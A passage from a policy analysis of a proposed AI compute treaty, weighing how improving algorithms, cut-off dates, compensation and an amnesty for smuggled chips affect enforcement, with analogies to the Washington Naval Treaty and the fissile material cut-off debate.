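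There is good evidence that current methods work on older hardware at moderate scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, now an old design. A thousand of these chips would need 116 days for the same run. DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 30% of the speed assumed in the calculations in earlier sections, so real training can be slower than those calculations imply.

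### Would algorithms keep improving under a treaty?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on computation should also slow the improvement of algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on computation also produces better algorithms, so algorithms improve more slowly when computation grows more slowly. If this model is right, a treaty that held the number of chips constant would make old chips much less worrying than the table suggests.

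One important assumption in their model is that AI systems will not take over the research and keep improving algorithms on a fixed number of chips. That was easier to assume in November 2025 than it is now, when agents do a large part of the research at OpenAI. A hidden cluster could also benefit from research done elsewhere, legally or not, without running any experiments.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. If the computation needed for a capability keeps falling, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks at the same rate. The MIRI draft sets that limit at 16 H100s. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. At a sixfold rate this would take about 19 months, and at Scher's 20-fold rate 11 months. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer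 computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as these requirements fall, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to stop working. Inspectors can still watch registered chips and track new ones, whatever the limit. But after a year of sixfold progress, about 1,700 chips could do what 10,000 did before, and satellites are much less likely to spot a cluster that small.

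If a research ban instead works perfectly, the inspectors' job gets easier as hidden chips fail, but how quickly depends on the treaty's limit. As calculated earlier, 32 H100-equivalents can reach a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year. If 9% of its chips fail each year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about 61 years to shrink to that size. Under a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the safe size is 32,000, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 would shrink to it in about 12 years.

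### Which course each assumption favours

| Chip production | Algorithms | Hidden old chips | Course this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Keep improving | A tiny share, but each can do more every year | Exemption if the aim is to keep supervised developers ahead; monitoring if the aim is a fixed limit |
| Keeps growing | Stop improving | A tiny share that can do slightly less every year | Exemption, provided the training limit is high |
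| Capped or stopped | Keep improving | A large share, and each can do more every year | Monitoring, and early retirement of chips that inspectors can't monitor |
| Capped or stopped | Stop improving | A large share that can do slightly less every year | Monitoring, with lighter rules for small owners as chips fail |

A treaty that limits AI development is most likely to produce the third combination, at least in its early years. Governments can cap chip production by regulating a handful of factories, but they would have to supervise thousands of researchers and, increasingly, AI agents to stop algorithms from improving. Waiting for existing chips to matter less is therefore a poor plan for a strict treaty. If drafters exempt small clusters anyway to spare their owners, they should review the size limit every year, because better algorithms could make a cluster that was harmless at the cut-off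 date dangerous 12 months later.

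## Who gains from the cut-off date, and who pays

If old chips stay dangerous for years, it matters a lot which ones the treaty counts as old. Drafters have to choose a cut-off date, and owners who know it in advance can acquire more of whatever the treaty will exempt.

### Why a known date causes a rush

Suppose a treaty will exempt every chip a company owns on 1 January, monitor every later one and cap production. A company that planned to buy chips next year can buy them now. If hardware costs keep falling by 30% a year, a chip that costs $10,000 today would cost about $7,000 in a year, so buying early costs an extra $3,000 plus interest. Buying early is worthwhile if the company expects an exempt chip to be worth at least that much more to it than a monitored one. Governments have a similar incentive if the treaty will cut everyone's holdings by the same percentage. A country that doubles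 its stock before the baseline declaration will have twice as many chips after every cut as it would have had otherwise.

Ordinary growth in the chip stock is a problem even if nobody rushes to add chips before the cut-off date. The table shows how much the world's stock would grow, at 2.5-fold a year, in the time three treaties took to enter into force. The Washington Naval Treaty's dates come from ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

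| Treaty | From signature to entry into force | Growth of the chip stock in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 18 months | 4-fold |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | 5-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 months | 50-fold |

Factories and power grids might not keep up that pace for four years, so the four-year figure is the least realistic. But if the cut-off is the date the treaty enters into force, even an 18-month wait makes most of the exempt stock newer than the treaty's text.

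Developers can train new models faster than they can add chips. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 12 days, and about 50 such runs in 20 months. It would have a reason to postpone safety work that might delay a run past the cut-off date.

### Guns in 1994 and Nvidia's H20 in 2025

In 1994 the United States banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" but let people keep and resell those made before the law took effect. Researchers funded by the National Institute of Justice, a US government agency, found that manufacturers increased production before that date. Prices jumped around the time of enactment, but manufacturers had made so many extra guns that the shortage lasted only months, and prices then fell. The researchers concluded that the banned weapons had probably become more available generally, at least in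 the short term.

Chipmakers probably couldn't raise production as quickly as gunmakers did, because new chip factories take years to build. A rush for chips would raise prices and affect which buyers get the available supply more than it would increase production.

Chinese companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 in early 2025 because they expected Washington to restrict it. They ordered at least $16 billion worth in three months, Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. According to a Nikkei Asia article carried by KrASIA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million of the chips (150,000 H100-equivalents), roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The US government imposed a licence requirement in April, and deliveries fell well short of the orders. The buyers had not known when the restriction would come. If Washington had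 announced a June date in advance, Nvidia would have had two more months to ship.

### A past date, a freeze or early application

Setting the reference date in the past removes most of the reason to rush to buy chips, because any chip bought after that date counts as new. The NPT's 1967 date worked this way. For chips, drafters could use the day before governments announce negotiations, and check holdings on that day against manufacturers' sales records. A developer could prove that a model existed by a certain date by publishing a hash of its weights by then, which would reveal nothing about the weights themselves. Governments could ask developers to start publishing hashes now.

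A cut-off date set in the past changes only the legal status of chips bought after it. Those chips would still be in data centres when the treaty took effect, and their owners would complain that they had bought them lawfully.

An interim freeze limits the growth itself. Scher and colleagues point to the SALT I agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and both countries then put more on each missile. A chip freeze should therefore limit total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, rather than the number of chips.

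A complete 20-month freeze on AI chips could delay about $1.7 trillion of spending, based on Epoch AI's estimate that spending on AI infrastructure was close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. A milder version would let each country keep buying chips at the previous year's rate. After growing 2.5-fold in the previous year, the world's stock would double in 20 months instead of growing almost fivefold.

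Another weakness of a voluntary freeze is that a state can decline to join. According to the Pakistani think tank CISS (2026), the United States complained at the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons.

Provisional application makes part of a treaty binding before the whole treaty enters into force. Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention this way in September 2013, and inspectors were overseeing the destruction of equipment there before the Convention took effect for Syria in October. A state can end provisional application by announcing that it doesn't intend to join. Domestic law can also limit what a government can apply provisionally. An American president can already restrict chip exports, but would probably need Congress to limit domestic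 purchases.

Drafters can combine these measures by using a past date to determine which holdings count as old, and by applying the duty to declare and a limit on purchases provisionally from signature. Relying on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention would be riskier, because it probably permits ordinary buying.

### The battleship Japan refused to scrap

The Washington Naval Treaty had to deal with warships that were still under construction. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships and scrap many of those they had or were building. All the powers were spending heavily on their navies and wanted to spend less. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000 (three-fifths as much), and France and Italy to 175,000 each.

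The treaty's drafters named the existing ships instead of writing a general definition. Article II, in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), let each power keep the ships on its list. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, "built or building". The American scrapping list, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, gives the ages of 28 ships for immediate disposal. Thirteen have an age of zero because they were unfinished.

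Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, which he counted as unfinished. Japan had hurried the ship into service shortly before the conference and insisted on keeping it. According to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the compromise let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States complete two battleships that were over 90% finished, and Britain build two new ones. In exchange, the powers scrapped more of their older ships, which for the United States meant the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*, both 12 years old.

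Letting Japan keep one ship therefore led to five modern battleships beyond what Hughes had proposed, according to Navy General Board, another naval-history site. The site also reports that Britain had formally ordered new warships a few weeks before the conference purely to bargain with, and that the Treasury did not intend to pay for them.

### Half-built data centres and unfinished training runs

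AI companies announce huge data centres years before they finish them. If planned capacity counted towards a country's baseline, governments could gain bargaining power from announcements alone. A treaty should count only chips that owners had installed, or at least received, by the reference date.

That rule would also avoid an argument like the one over the *Mutsu*, because part of a data centre can count as old and the rest as new. Suppose a company has installed 60,000 H100-equivalents by the cut-off date at a site planned for 200,000. Those 60,000 are old, and the other 140,000 fall under the rules for new chips. The company could still finish the building and fill it with ordinary servers, much as the United States completed two of its unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, as aircraft carriers.

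Negotiators could list the largest sites by name, as the naval treaty did with ships. By the estimates given earlier, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres of at least 10 megawatts worldwide, and many contain few AI chips. Smaller sites are too numerous to list and would need a general rule.

An unfinished training run is worth much more than an unfinished battleship, because developers save working versions of the model as they go. If capability rises with the logarithm of training computation, as Ho and colleagues assumed, the last 10% of a run is worth only a small fraction of what a tenfold increase in computation would add:

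$$\frac{\log(1/0.9)}{\log 10} \approx 4.6\%$$

The real loss from stopping early would be somewhat larger, because developers often change the training settings near the end of a run to improve the model further. Even so, a treaty could stop every run above its limit on the cut-off date and treat the latest saved version as an already-trained model. An exception for runs that were "90% complete" would be easy to abuse, because a developer can change the planned length of a run at any time.

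### Why there is no fissile material treaty

In 1993 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by consensus that December. Governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover the material they already had. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where they planned to negotiate it, works by consensus, so a single member can block the treaty.

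In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon produced a mandate that everyone could accept. His report to the Conference on Disarmament (1995) called for a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. It recorded that some delegations thought the mandate covered only future production, while others thought it included past production or the management of existing material. The report postponed this dispute by stating that the mandate didn't prevent anyone from raising these issues.

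The United States has argued that the treaty should cover only new production. As the Acronym Institute describes it, the case for a narrow mandate in 1995 was that a ban would permanently cap military production by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and bring some inspection to India, Israel and Pakistan, and that further measures could follow once states trusted one another more. In 2015 the five said jointly that they were ready to negotiate. A ban on production alone would require little change from most of them, because they already had large stocks and had stopped adding to them.

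Pakistan, which has less material than India, said in 2013 that such a treaty would "lock in the advantage of those with the larger stockpiles". According to the Pacific Forum, Pakistan objects that the treaty would be discriminatory and would upset the balance in South Asia. NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)* reports that Iran, South Africa, Switzerland and Ireland also wanted existing stocks included.

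As a compromise, a 2009 draft by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, would let states keep the material in their weapons but require them to declare any surplus and put it under IAEA monitoring, along with whatever later disarmament released. The uninspected stock would shrink over time, but no state would have to give up an advantage at the start. Governments haven't adopted the draft, and more than 31 years after Shannon's report, they still haven't begun negotiating a text.

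### American and Chinese shares of AI chips

A ban on new AI chips would leave the United States leading China by roughly 7 to 1, based on the shares given earlier (72% and about 10%). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's share depends on what negotiators count. Koopmanschap and Barten assign it 1.12 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5% of the end-2025 total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the figure at about 2.8 million, an eighth of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's estimate includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad through the cloud. A treaty should assign rented chips to the country where they are located, because that country's government can let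 inspectors in. But Chinese companies could then lose access to those chips if the host government ordered the cloud company to cut them off.

China could make Pakistan's argument, but without a treaty it is forecast to fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. In 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computation from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. A cap on production would therefore keep the gap from widening, at least for the next few years. Beijing may not believe this forecast, or may expect new Huawei designs to close the gap after 2030. It may also be unwilling to sign a treaty that locks in a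 lag it considers temporary.

In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a smaller navy than the United States and Britain, partly because they agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japanese resentment of the ratio still grew, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. An AI treaty might last longer if it set a date for reviewing national shares.

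The United States could also let China use monitored chips to catch up part of the way. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents and these shares still hold, the United States has 36 million and China 5 million. To reach Japan's ratio of 3 to 5, China would need another 16.6 million, worth $166 billion at $10,000 each. The loss of warning time would be small, because both countries could already break a strict training limit very quickly. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take the United States about 8 hours and China 2.3 days, or 13 hours with the extra chips. Washington would probably object more to the additional AI agents that China could run for military and commercial work.

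### Compensating the owners

When the United States restricted exports of the H20 chip, it didn't compensate Nvidia. The company took a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading (Fortune, 2025). Export controls can impose such losses on a manufacturer without compensation because the government isn't taking anything from it.

The Takings Clause of the Constitution's Fifth Amendment would require the US government to pay for any chips it confiscated. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about raisins, that the clause protects movable goods as well as land. Restrictions on use, which would probably include monitoring a data centre or limiting its training runs, are less likely to require payment. In 1979 the court held that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, even for people who had acquired the feathers legally. It is harder to predict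 whether the government would have to pay for chips it ordered owners to destroy. Federal courts refused compensation to gun owners after a 2018 rule made them destroy or surrender bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, but the owners of billions of dollars' worth of chips would sue.

If each H100-equivalent is worth $10,000, 50 million of them would be worth $500 billion, or about half a year of the industry's capital spending. The American share would be $360 billion, and most of the money would go to a few very rich companies. Retiring only the 10% of chips that inspectors found hardest to monitor would cost about $50 billion worldwide. Waiting two years would also cut the cost by about half if prices keep falling by 30% a year.

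The MIRI draft's voluntary schemes are much cheaper because most owners would keep their chips. Besides buying chips, governments could subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues think these schemes would help most with clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100 draws about 0.1 megawatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $70,000 a year. If such clusters held 1% of the world's chips, giving them all free electricity would cost governments about $350 million a year, while buying the chips would cost $5 billion.

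Compensation can encourage the rush to buy chips that a cut-off date is meant to prevent. If a government promises to buy every chip at market price, a company risks little by ordering more. Governments should therefore pay the full price only for chips bought before the cut-off date, as far as constitutional law allows.

The draft doesn't specify who would pay for these schemes, though it requires the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to fund the international agency's regular budget. If each government compensated the owners in its own country, American taxpayers would pay the most and American companies would receive the most. The United States might still pay for some chips abroad, as it did for uranium from Russian weapons, if that were the quickest way to get those chips under control.

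### An amnesty for smuggled chips

Smuggled chips make up a large part of what China would have to declare. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Court cases and press reports account for nearly 300,000. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

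Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so a Chinese amnesty alone would achieve little. Their owners have more to fear from the United States, which could sanction them or cut off their suppliers. American investigators would also learn from a chip's serial number who first bought it, which would lead them to the smugglers. The United States would therefore have to promise not to punish owners for chips they declared, and not to use the declarations as evidence against their suppliers. It could still prosecute smugglers on evidence from other sources.

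Critics could object that an amnesty rewards people who broke American law, and that expecting one would encourage more smuggling. A past reference date would also help with this. The amnesty would cover only chips that had reached China by that date and that owners declared within a few months. Inspectors would treat any undeclared chips found after that as deliberately hidden.

Washington might also demand that smuggled chips not count towards China's baseline. If the treaty based later cuts or purchases on the baseline, China would lose by declaring these chips and so have a reason to hide them. Counting them would add 660,000 H100-equivalents to China's baseline, or 1.3% of a world stock of 50 million. That seems a small concession, since the same chips, undeclared and working together, could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 25 minutes.
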